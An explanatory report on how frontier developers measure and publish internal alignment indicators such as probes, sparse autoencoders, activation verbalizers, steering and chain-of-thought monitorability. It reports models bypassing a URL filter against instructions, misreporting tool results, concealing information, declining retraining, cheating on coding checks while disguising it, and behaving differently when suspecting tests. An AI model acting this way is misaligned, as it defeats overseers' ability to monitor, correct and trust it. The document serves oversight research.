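# Standardized reporting of internal model indicators by frontier AI developers

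## What is an internal indicator, and why can outsiders not measure it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, usually release a new model with a system card, a document that reports how the model did in tests of capability and safety. Some of those tests concern alignment, meaning whether the model pursues what its developers and users want. Most of the evidence is behavioural, meaning that testers put the model in a situation and judge what it writes or does. A smaller share is internal and comes from the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, reasoning text that its users never see, or the way engineers built and trained it. Standardized reporting would mean that developers publish this internal evidence in a common form, so that readers could compare it across models and companies.

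Testers cannot answer some questions about a model by watching its behaviour alone. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) set up a case in which two models deny having the same secret goal. Researchers had trained that goal into only one of them, so only that model is lying, but the visible text does not show which one it is. A detector that read the models' internal numbers caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) compare testing by outputs alone to doing biology without a microscope.

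An internal indicator is a quantity computed from a model's activations, weights, hidden reasoning text or architecture, rather than from its final answers, and used as evidence about the model's alignment. This evidence comes from four sources: activations, hidden reasoning text, architecture, and the training record. The training record fits the definition loosely, since it describes how the developer trained the model and is not computed from the finished model. It is included because the hidden reasoning is hard to interpret without it.

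### Reading activations

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which people generally cannot interpret by looking at them directly.

A probe is a simple classifier that learns to distinguish two kinds of activations. Researchers collect transcripts with labels such as "lie" and "honest", record the activations for each, and fit the classifier to the labels. The simplest probe is a logistic regression on one layer at one token, and it returns a score between 0 and 1. Good labels are hard to get because nobody can look up what a model believes. Hollinsworth and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by using transcripts that contain proof of the label, such as one where a model reads a tool's result and then misreports it. They trained on about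 153,000 transcripts and then tested the probes on the secret-goal denials, which contain no such proof. The probe that did so well there was larger and read many layers and tokens at once. An earlier team had found probes ineffective in the same setting, so a poor result may reflect a poor probe.

A probe can find only what its maker chose to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels at the start. An SAE is an auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. The features are labeled afterward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which a person or a model looks at the inputs on which a feature is most active and notes what they share. If a feature were most active on passages about forged invoices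 and false alibis, one labeler might call it "fabrication" and another "crime".

An activation verbalizer describes activations in ordinary English instead of using a dictionary. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained verbalizers on several of Anthropic's Claude models. One model turns an activation into a short text, a second tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and both are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet whose first line has a man grabbing a carrot. At the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second, the verbalizer's text mentioned a rabbit, and Claude then rhymed with "rabbit". The same text also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere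 in the poem. The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true or even readable. They stay in English because the verbalizer is first trained on written summaries and then penalized for drifting from that style.

Steering means adding or removing a direction in a model's activations during a run to see how its behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used it to test whether the model had planned to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the description of the model's activations so that "rabbit" became "mouse" and "carrot" became "cheese", turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at the end of the first line. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead, though only about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan was in the activations and influenced the output, which a description alone cannot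 establish.

Much of the interest in these tools is in evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This awareness is called verbalized if the model mentions it in its reasoning, and unverbalized if only its activations suggest it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down, along with something it could use to blackmail him. In some runs Claude declined to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, yet the verbalizer's text included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." It is unclear how far to trust that sentence. Anthropic warns that these explanations can be wrong, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they have no ground truth, because nobody can observe a model's beliefs. They could still check that the measurement moved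 as expected. It was higher on tests than on real conversations, and it fell when they rewrote the tests to look more realistic. So the method looks more reliable for comparing two conditions than for estimating an absolute rate of evaluation awareness.

### Reasoning text, architecture and the training record

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought (CoT) is ordinary text, so a person or another model can read it and, for example, count how often the model writes that it suspects it is being tested. Researchers also measure how reliable this text is as evidence about the model. CoT monitorability is how well a monitor that reads the chain of thought can detect a property of the model's behaviour. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its own chain of thought. High controllability is worrying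 because a model that can change its written reasoning on request could perhaps also keep something out of it.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives a structural reason to expect the text to carry real reasoning in transformers, the standard design for language models. Within one pass, a transformer moves information up through its layers and never back down. To use a result from a late layer in an early one, the model has to write a token and read it in again. A task with enough steps that each depend on the last therefore pushes some of the work into the text.

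Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do without passing through a readable step such as text. In a standard transformer, it grows roughly with the number of layers. A model that fed its internal state directly back into itself, without producing text in between, could keep chaining hidden steps for as long as it ran, so its depth would be far larger. An architectural indicator like this describes how much hidden reasoning a model could do, but not whether the model uses it to do anything bad.

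*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version that a developer can determine before training starts, from the design, the training recipe and the planned deployment. Later reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores on its outputs, does not change the number. This makes it easy to determine, but two models can have the same depth even if training has made the reasoning text of one much less trustworthy.

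Readers need the training record to judge a clean chain of thought, because they need to know whether training put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that reasoning text is readable largely because models learn to write by imitating people, and that this argument weakens as training adds other incentives. If the graders, the people or programs that score a model's output during training, can see the chain of thought and mark down suspicious passages, the model may learn to write innocent-looking reasoning whatever it computes underneath. A low rate of troubling reasoning would then mean very little. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that frontier developers have accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought many times.

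### What a closed model shows its users

These tools are not secret. If a developer releases a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it), anyone with enough computing power can probe it, steer it or work out its depth. Hollinsworth and colleagues worked on open models such as Qwen3.5, and Sheffield and colleagues compared depth across a series of open-weight models. Only the training record remains unavailable to outsiders, unless the developer describes it.

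The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and runs the model on the company's machines. Users send inputs through a product or a programming interface and get back text, but not the model's activations.

Developers could return the chain of thought with the answer, since it is only text, but they usually do not. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a page of its developer documentation, says that users can see how many reasoning tokens the model used and can ask for a summary, but cannot see the raw tokens. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* says this is "for safety". OpenAI lets people read the raw chain of thought of gpt-oss, its open-weight model, but its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* rules this out for its hosted models "for the time being". Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent page for Claude, describes a similar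 policy, under which newer models return an empty reasoning field by default. Users can turn on a summary written by a different model, but no setting returns the original. Anthropic's stated reason is "preventing misuse", and some of its models may refuse a request to repeat their reasoning in the answer.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning to users, but the Claude 4 models that followed return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026).

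Summaries are poor data for measurement. For example, an outsider who counted how often a model mentions being in a test would count only the mentions that the summarizer kept.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that companies often limit professional evaluators to a model's outputs, sometimes with the chain of thought, which is little more than users see. They explain that deeper access makes it easier to steal weights or copy a design. Even the probabilities a model assigns to its next word can reveal its size and architecture. Setting up secure access also takes staff time that a company may not have. Charnock and colleagues think safeguards from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms, could probably handle both problems. For now, outsiders who want an internal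 indicator for a closed model depend on what its developer chooses to publish.

### Why one figure is not enough

People want these figures mostly because of one question. As capability rises from model to model, do the signs of alignment keep up?

Suppose a developer reports that its new model showed unverbalized evaluation awareness in 20% of test transcripts. Nobody can tell from that figure alone whether 20% is high. If the two previous models scored 5% and then 10% on the same tests, the trend would suggest that the models are getting better at spotting tests, and that good behaviour in a test is becoming weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic has claimed that recent Claude models increasingly suspect its safety scenarios of being tests, a claim that can only be supported by comparing results across successive models.

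A series of indicator readings can mislead, because the accuracy of the measuring tool can change along with the model. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained probes to pick out deceptive arguments in open models of different sizes. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion, and passed 90% on versions trained to reason.

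Suppose three models of increasing size each lie in 10 answers out of 100, and a probe errs equally often on lies and on honest answers. If the probe is 50% accurate on the smallest model, it flags 50 answers. At 75% accuracy on the next model it flags about 30, because there are fewer false alarms, and at 90% on the largest it flags 18. The published figures would look like progress in honesty, though all three models lied equally often. If the developer also published the probe's error rates for each model, readers could correct for this.

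### Who took the measurement

Even a well-made series is useful only if readers have good reason to believe it, and the developer's own report is the weakest reason. When people raised concerns about the architecture of OpenAI's Astra model, the company's chief scientist replied that the depth of its current frontier models was within a factor of two of GPT-4's (quoted by Sheffield and colleagues). That may well be true, but readers can't check it without access to the design.

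A report is more credible once an outsider has reviewed it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for the release of gpt-oss, the company deliberately retrained the model to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing the methods and results, and OpenAI changed parts of the procedure on their advice. The assessors did not repeat the experiment, which in OpenAI's view needed infrastructure that few organisations outside the major laboratories have. Training a verbalizer on a frontier model may need similar infrastructure, since it takes reinforcement learning on two copies of the model. Outside review can expose a bad method, but the reviewer still works from data that the company produced and chose to share.

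Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, accept that some of what auditors need to see should stay confidential, but think outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework". They propose four levels of assurance, with auditors relying less on the company's word at each higher level. The first level is the best anyone does today. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, auditors could rule out material deception by the company.

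Independent replication, in which an outside party obtains the same result through its own measurements, is the strongest grade of evidence. OpenAI invites outside teams to test unreleased models with their own methods, and has let some of them read the raw chain of thought. But its contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require written approval before a team publishes, so the public still gets the result through the company. Replication also requires the same model to stay available. Because developers replace their models often, Charnock and colleagues ask for stable access, which would let an evaluator keep testing a version after its successor comes out.

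## What do developers publish about activations and features?

Anthropic's system cards for its Claude models contain a long series of activation results, which makes them useful for seeing whether readers can follow an internal indicator over time. Between Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the company used activations mainly to find suspicious transcripts from training, investigate odd behaviour, and check whether its models behave well only when they suspect they are being tested.

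### Scanning training transcripts

After a model has learned to predict text, its developer turns it into an assistant through post-training, partly by reinforcement learning on a very large number of tasks. This produces far more transcripts than people can read, so Anthropic uses activations to choose which ones to examine.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an SAE with about 3 million features, trained on the middle layer of an early snapshot of the model saved partway through training. The researchers used it to investigate a strange test result. During a simulated chat about research into the inner workings of AI models, a snapshot ran a web search that returned invented news that Anthropic had shut down its own work in the field during a crisis. The model kept this from the user and answered that the research was making interesting progress.

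While the model processed the search results, a feature for prompt injection became active. A prompt injection is text that someone plants in a model's input to manipulate it, and Anthropic trains its models to ignore such text. Features that Anthropic had labelled "ignoring prompt injections" and "holding back one's true thoughts" were also active. The model had apparently treated the news as an attack and ignored it, as its training encouraged, but it also represented its silence as concealment. Anthropic then monitored these features on a random subset of training transcripts and found the same pattern in "a number of" them, which is too vague to compare with a later model's rate.

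Feature labels can also mislead. The same SAE had a feature that Anthropic called "fraud/deception" because it was most active on descriptions of scams. It also became active when a user asked the model to roleplay in a harmless training exercise for call-centre staff. The feature may have been part of a check for deception before the model complied, but Anthropic could not rule out that the model represented the roleplay itself as deceptive. If a developer published the share of transcripts in which a "deception" feature was active, the figure would include harmless roleplay as well as fraud.

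Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports how often some features were active on reinforcement learning transcripts. One class of features for evaluation awareness was active on about 0.1% of the transcripts for reasons that the researchers judged genuine. A feature for panic and anxiety was active on about 0.5% of all the transcripts, including cases where the model kept switching between two answers to a maths problem.

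These rates depend on the training tasks as well as the model. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 had to use a database that nobody had set up, and it raised the possibility that the empty database was part of a test. If Anthropic had repaired tasks like this one, the rate of evaluation awareness would probably have fallen without any change to the model.

Anthropic later relied on probes for this monitoring. It traces the approach to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. For Mythos 5, it trained probes for dishonesty, emotions, evaluation awareness and reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task). It ran the probes on every transcript for most of post-training, whereas it had monitored only a fraction of transcripts for Opus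 4.6. A Claude model then sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and staff read the most worrying ones.

Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that this revealed, but it never used the probe scores directly as a training signal. Rewarding low scores would have carried the same risk as penalizing suspicious reasoning text, because the model might have learned only to avoid triggering the probes.

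The probes sometimes flagged the right transcript for an unexpected reason. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a coding session in which the model found the finished solution in the project's history, used it, and did not mention it in its final report. The label hardly matters if a person then reads the transcript, but it would matter a great deal in a comparison of two models' average boredom scores. Anthropic's account of the monitoring gives no error rates for the probes, which readers would need for that comparison.

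It is even unclear whether an emotion score should rise or fall. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic built directions for different emotions from stories about characters who felt them. Steering the model toward positive emotions increased its destructive actions, and steering it toward negative emotions reduced them.

### Investigating single cases

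Much of what Anthropic publishes about activations concerns individual transcripts. Unlike a rate, these case studies can show why a model did something, but they also show how easily a single tool can mislead.

Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what its tools had returned. In one test, a tool returned 492 for a maths problem whose correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that the tool had returned 491. The first analysis found features for deception, so Anthropic checked whether the model meant to deceive.

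The researchers drew an attribution graph, which traces how some features activate others on the way to an output. The model had computed 491 while processing the question, before it called the tool, and this earlier result outweighed the tool's answer. Deception features became active after the model wrote 491. An activation verbalizer, which Anthropic called an activation oracle at the time, also produced a description of the assistant giving "a subtly wrong answer". The researchers concluded that the model had not set out to deceive anyone, but afterwards represented what it had written as misleading. Counting active deception features alone would therefore have wrongly classified the answer as a lie.

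These "activation oracles" were probably an early form of the natural language autoencoder. A few months later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described using natural language autoencoders in the same audit of Opus 4.6. Readers who compare the two documents have to work out that the two names may refer to the same method.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic gave a natural language autoencoder to a Claude model acting as an investigator, which looked for places where the verbalizer's text conflicted with Mythos 5's written reasoning. In one transcript, Mythos 5 had instructions not to access the internet directly, and a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web page. It wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable, and then it split the web address into fragments. The verbalizer's text for those fragments included "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". Mythos 5 was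 probably trying to bypass the filter, but the verbalizer adds little here, because there are few other reasons to split up a web address that a filter has just blocked.

In another case, the verbalizer's output included a possible explanation that was missing from the transcript. A user asked for an exhaustive search of a knowledge base. Mythos 5 made one tool call, said there were no relevant papers, and stopped. The verbalizer's text mentioned "token budget exhaustion", although a counter showed that the model had 2.43 million tokens left. Anthropic suggests that a mistaken association with a nearly empty budget was part of the reason the model stopped. That is plausible, but Anthropic describes no steering experiment on this transcript to test it.

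The most alarming descriptions are among the hardest to trust. In a simulated session, an investigator asked Mythos 5 to consent to retraining. The model calmly declined and wrote that it would not sabotage anything, but the verbalizer's text mentioned "weighing sabotage". Anthropic points out that the conversation was about the model's autonomy and its objections to retraining, so the verbalizer's text may have reflected the topic rather than the model's intentions. The company treats all such text as evidence that the model associates a situation with a concept, not as a reliable record of its reasoning.

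Anthropic chose these cases because they were among the most notable it found in transcripts its monitoring had already flagged, so they do not show how often a model's text and its activations conflict.

### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic uses steering to check whether a model behaves better when it suspects a test. The researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, one says the assistant is being tested in a simulated conversation, and the other says it is just having a conversation. They subtract one set of activations from the other to get a direction that roughly represents "this is a test". They then suppress that direction while the model takes an alignment test and see whether its behaviour gets worse. As a control, they also suppress directions unrelated to testing.

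Anthropic first found, with Claude Sonnet 4.5, that this could produce a moderate rise in misaligned behaviour. In response, it removed parts of its training process that it suspected of teaching models to spot tests. Unlike with Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic did not train Opus 4.5 on scenarios that deliberately offer a model a chance to do something seriously wrong.

The effect on Opus 4.5 seemed weaker. Anthropic measured it partly with an automated behavioural audit, in which one Claude model tests another in simulated scenarios and a Claude model scores the transcripts. Suppressing the test directions typically made the model write less often about being tested and modestly increased misaligned behaviour. Suppressing random features had a similar but weaker effect, so some of the increase came merely from disturbing the model. In three other scenarios, where a model could sabotage research, frame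 someone for a crime or blackmail an engineer, only the blackmail rate rose, and the increase was slight.

When Anthropic suppressed the direction from the testing and conversation prompts in Opus 4.6, the model misbehaved moderately more often in the audit. It mostly became more willing to help users with misuse and to follow harmful instructions in its system prompt, the text a business uses to set up the model for its product. It misbehaved more often than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less often than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. Suppressing the other directions had much less effect.

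Anthropic changed its method between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the results are not enough to conclude that suspicion of tests mattered more to Opus 4.6. For Opus 4.5 it steered at the middle layer, with a strength of 0.25 times the average size of the activations there. For Opus 4.6 it steered at every layer, with a strength of 0.1 on a scale set by the middle layer. It also changed the controls from random SAE features to pairs of sentences, such as one in which a train arrives and one in which it leaves. In both cases the researchers chose roughly the greatest strength that left the model's writing normal, which is sensible for each model but does not make the two interventions equally strong. Anthropic had already warned that its Opus 4.5 results were not "apples-to-apples" comparable with those for Sonnet 4.5, though it still judged the effect on Opus 4.5 to be noticeably weaker.

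Even a well-controlled increase has two possible explanations. The model may behave better in tests than in real use, so the tests make it look safer than it is. Alternatively, as Anthropic suggests, considering whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises attempted misuse. If it also does this with real users, it would be just as careful with them, and suppressing the direction would remove a safeguard that works outside tests.

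Finding no change in behaviour after steering can also mislead, because steering may leave much of the model's awareness of being tested in place. When Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 on the blackmail test, the model almost stopped mentioning tests and its misbehaviour stayed near zero, but the verbalizer still detected signs of unverbalized awareness at a fairly high rate. The low misbehaviour is encouraging but weaker evidence than it looks, since the model may still have represented the scenario as a test in many of those runs.

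### Counting unverbalized awareness

Anthropic has also tried to estimate how common unverbalized evaluation awareness is, and it has changed the unit of measurement along the way.

For Opus 4.6, Anthropic took 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses on the blackmail test, ran the verbalizer on the activations at those tokens, and had another Claude model check the descriptions for evaluation awareness. It counted a transcript as evaluation-aware if at least one of the 50 descriptions suggested awareness. By this measure, Anthropic found "very high rates" of unverbalized awareness, which it showed in a chart. It had picked the blackmail test partly because the scenario is one of its least realistic, so the result is weak evidence about the model's awareness in other tests.

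For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 300 tokens from each transcript and reported the percentage whose descriptions showed evaluation awareness. If 1% of a model's tokens produced such descriptions and were scattered at random, this measure would give 1%. The Opus 4.6 rule, which counts a transcript if at least one of 50 tokens qualifies, would give 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. These tokens probably cluster in real transcripts, which would lower the 40% figure, but the two measures would still give very different numbers for the same model.

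The choice of tokens also affects the result. Anthropic counted only text that Mythos 5 produced, because awareness there seemed most likely to affect its actions. Measured awareness was even higher on user messages and system prompts.

Anthropic also scored the same transcripts with three probes built from pairs of contrasting prompts. The probes represent testing as opposed to conversation, sensitivity to monitoring, and an agent that behaves differently when someone is watching. For each transcript, the researchers took the highest score on each probe, expressed it as a number of standard deviations above the average for real coding work inside Anthropic, and averaged the three results. The comparison with real use makes this more informative than a raw probe score, but a new model's scores could change because its baseline changed.

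Finally, the researchers asked Mythos 5 three times at the end of each transcript how likely it was that the conversation was a synthetic test, and averaged the answers. This method doesn't require access to activations, so outsiders could use it on a public model, although they would not have Anthropic's transcripts.

All three methods found high rates of evaluation awareness across the audit, but they agreed only weakly about which transcripts showed it. Scenarios that Anthropic built from real internal coding sessions produced the least evaluation awareness, though still more than actual use did. Anthropic suggests that the methods may capture different aspects of evaluation awareness, or that the measurements may be noisy or flawed. Either way, a developer that published only one of the three measurements would make the evidence seem much stronger than it is.

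### Awareness of graders

A model can also represent the fact that its work will be graded. Anthropic calls this grader awareness and studied it in the coding tasks it uses to train its models. A model with this awareness might learn to please the grader instead of doing the task well.

The researchers sampled 50 tokens from the model's text in each training episode and ran the verbalizer on them. A Claude model then read the verbalizer's descriptions, along with information about the task, and judged whether the model had unverbalized grader awareness. It classified any such awareness as nominal if the model merely represented the existence of a grader, or exploitative if the model considered how to satisfy one. Most of the awareness was nominal. Exploitative awareness appeared almost only in tasks that Anthropic had already classed as high-risk, where a model could more easily exploit an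 AI grader.

Because the verbalizer can invent things, the researchers checked these results with probes. The probes gave higher readings on transcripts that the verbalizer had marked as grader-aware and on the high-risk tasks overall. An SAE did not detect grader awareness. Anthropic thinks the SAE either lacked suitable features or had features the researchers failed to identify, since grader awareness is a complicated concept. If Anthropic had relied only on its SAE, as it largely did when it monitored Opus 4.5, it might have reported no sign of grader awareness in the same model.

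The researchers also steered against grader awareness, which made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following the user's instructions. Its training score fell too, which suggests that the graders had been rewarding these habits. Anthropic saw no large increase in misaligned behaviour, and found little grader awareness in transcripts of real internal work. It did not test whether steering toward grader awareness would make the model cheat more.

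All of this work used a different version of Mythos 5 from the one Anthropic released. Anthropic warns that the differences could significantly change the results, so the findings are better evidence about its training process than about the released model.

### Do the results form a trend?

The main results in the three cards, with the methods behind them, are as follows.

| Model and date of card | Indicator | Method | Result as Anthropic states it | What Anthropic published about the method |
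|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Effect of suppressing evaluation awareness | Steering at the middle layer, strength 0.25 | Modest rise in misaligned behaviour in audits, with a weaker effect from random features | Layer, strength and some of the prompts |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Effect of suppressing evaluation awareness | Steering at all layers, strength 0.1 | Moderate rise from one of four directions | Layers, strength and some of the prompts |
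| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Evaluation awareness during training | SAE features | About 1 in 1,000 transcripts | Approximate layer and how researchers found the features |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Unverbalized evaluation awareness on the blackmail test | Verbalizer, any of 50 tokens | "Very high rates", with a chart | Sampling and counting rule, with training details left to a later paper |
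| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Evaluation awareness across audits | Probes, verbalizer on 300 tokens, follow-up question | High on all three, with weak agreement between them | Sampling, scoring rule and some of the prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (different version) | Unverbalized grader awareness | Verbalizer on 50 tokens, with probes as a check | Higher in high-risk coding tasks, and rising during training | Sampling, judging procedure and probe prompts |

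Anthropic's results are most useful as a trend when they follow one model through training. The company applied the same measures of grader awareness to successive snapshots, and both nominal and exploitative awareness rose in the high-risk tasks. A verbalizer may work better on some snapshots than others, which could affect the trend, but a separate monitor that used only the model's reasoning text also showed the rise.

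Anthropic follows SAE features through training in a similar way, by listing those whose activity changes most between snapshots. In Sonnet 4.5, this revealed a large increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests. The results for the next two large models are harder to compare. During the training of Opus 4.5, a feature for storytelling prose became more active on the sabotage, framing and blackmail scenarios, and Anthropic thought that the model might increasingly be treating them as fiction. In Opus 4.6, features for AI characters in science fiction became less active on the same family of tests. However, Anthropic trained a new SAE for Opus 4.6, and in both cases researchers looked through the lists by hand and reported the changes that seemed notable. Readers therefore can't tell whether the two models changed in opposite directions, or whether the storytelling feature would also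 have become more active in Opus 4.6.

When comparing models, Anthropic mostly describes the trend in words. It has no evidence of a "dramatic or discontinuous increase" in evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 relative to its earlier models, though it calls the absolute level significant. This would be consistent with a slow rise over several releases. In the summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic again makes the comparison in words, writing that the model shows "no new concerning alignment properties".

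The pair of prompts about testing and conversation is the most consistent part of Anthropic's method. Anthropic used it to steer Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 and to build one of its probes for Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the rise in misaligned behaviour after it interfered with evaluation awareness as moderate for Sonnet 4.5, modest for Opus 4.5 and moderate for Opus 4.6, and calls the changes in Mythos 5 "generally limited". Because the layers, strengths and tests differed between models, these descriptions do not establish whether the problem is growing or shrinking.

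## What do developers publish about hidden reasoning?

Developers have come closer to a common measure for reasoning text than for activations. The push for one began in July 2025, when *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) urged frontier developers to measure how well a monitor can oversee a model by reading its chain of thought, and to publish the results. Its authors worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute, and several smaller research groups, but they wrote as individuals, so the paper does not commit any company to its recommendations.

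### What the 2025 paper asked for

Like Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Korbak and colleagues argue that hard tasks force a transformer to write out some of its reasoning. They add that models often do so on easier tasks too, but warn that new architectures or changes in training could end both.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" asks developers to build tests of monitorability and converge on standard ones. Once credible tests exist, it recommends that developers run them periodically and publish the results, method and limitations in their system cards. It also recommends that developers consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model.

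These requests leave developers a lot of discretion. The request to publish applies only once credible tests exist, and it lapses if the tests "demonstrably lack safety value", but Korbak and colleagues do not say who should judge either condition. A developer could also publish a low or falling score, release the model anyway, and still have met the requests. In one of their examples, a developer accepts a small loss of monitorability because supervising the reasoning made the model much better aligned.

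They decided not to recommend that developers show users the chain of thought. Showing it might help users spot problems, but it would also give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look harmless, which could ruin it as evidence. They also did not ask developers to publish how often graders saw the chain of thought during training, although they list pressure from such grading among the main threats.

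### How OpenAI scores monitorability

In December 2025, OpenAI released a suite of 13 evaluations in three families, with 24 test environments in total, and summarised the study behind it in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In these tests, a monitor model reads some record of what another model did and answers a question about it, such as whether that model cheated.

In an intervention test, researchers change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. In a process test, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs certain theorems. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict behaviour that researchers can measure directly, such as writing code that cheats its own checks.

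The score is called g-mean². In its simple form, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out, it is the product of two rates:

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases that it does not flag. If a model cheats on 20 of 100 coding tasks, and the monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 8 of the 80 honest ones, sensitivity is 0.8, specificity is 0.9, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flagged everything would score 0. So would one that flagged nothing, even though it would be right on 80 of the 100 tasks. Flagging tasks by coin toss would score about 0.25, so a score near that is no better than chance.

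A monitor that scores 0.72 could catch 72% of the cheating with no false alarms, or 90% while also flagging a fifth of the honest work. In a million transcripts of which 100 contain cheating, the first monitor would raise 72 alarms, all of them real. The second would raise about 200,000, of which only 90 would be real. To judge whether a monitor would be useful in practice, readers need the share of cheating it catches and the share of honest work it leaves unflagged, as well as the product of the two.

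Intervention tests are harder to score because researchers can't tell which answers the change caused. Suppose a model picks an answer in 30 of 100 runs, and in 70 of 100 once researchers add a hint that points to it. The hint accounts for at least 40 of those 70 answers, but the model might have given the other 30 anyway. According to *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), OpenAI's score for these tests combines sensitivity with the geometric mean of two specificities, one of which comes from the runs without the hint. A monitor therefore loses points if it reports the hint's influence in runs that had no hint.

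Another problem is that a useless hint will sometimes appear to work by chance. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a language model called Beam, researchers correct for this by using one batch of responses to find the problems on which the change has an effect and a separate batch to compute the score.

In the December study, OpenAI found that monitors did much better with the chain of thought than with actions and final answers alone, and that longer chains were easier to monitor. Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint, helped further, but it helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, as a user of a closed model would, and not the new reasoning behind it. OpenAI also tracked monitorability through two of its large reinforcement learning runs and saw no material decline, though it warned that much larger runs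 might be different.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI ran the suite on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and reported a substantial decline. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol under three monitor scopes, which differ in what the monitor can see. GPT-5.6 Sol also served as the monitor.

| Monitor scope | What the monitor sees | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
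|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Inputs and chain of thought | Lower at most chain lengths, with a smaller gap on long chains |
| Actions only | Inputs, outputs, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| Full context | All of the above | Lower at most output lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row comes from length. Astra writes shorter chains and more often leaves the chain empty or nearly empty, so the monitor has less to read. On several tests the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares long chains of equal length, which shows how much each stretch of reasoning reveals. The loss still matters in practice, because the people who run a model choose its reasoning effort, not the length of its chains, and at medium effort Astra scored lower on almost every test.

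On some tests the gap persists in long chains of thought. In Patient Opinion, a set of health questions, a change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. The wording of short chains also matters. In Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra often described its cheating workarounds as normal code modularization, while GPT-5.6 Sol was more explicit that it was bypassing a constraint. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate, but a monitor can miss the cheating either way.

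Scores for single tests are less reliable than the averages. OpenAI reports an outcome-property result when at least three transcripts show the behaviour. With only three, one miss cuts the sensitivity by a third, which lowers the score. At medium effort, Astra's better action-only score on a test of asking for confirmation came mostly from two cases that the monitor missed in GPT-5.6 Sol's transcripts, and OpenAI does not count it as a real improvement. On two other tests the gain does look real, because Astra's final answers mentioned the change to the prompt more often. Readers could not distinguish these cases using the chart alone, so they also need the commentary.

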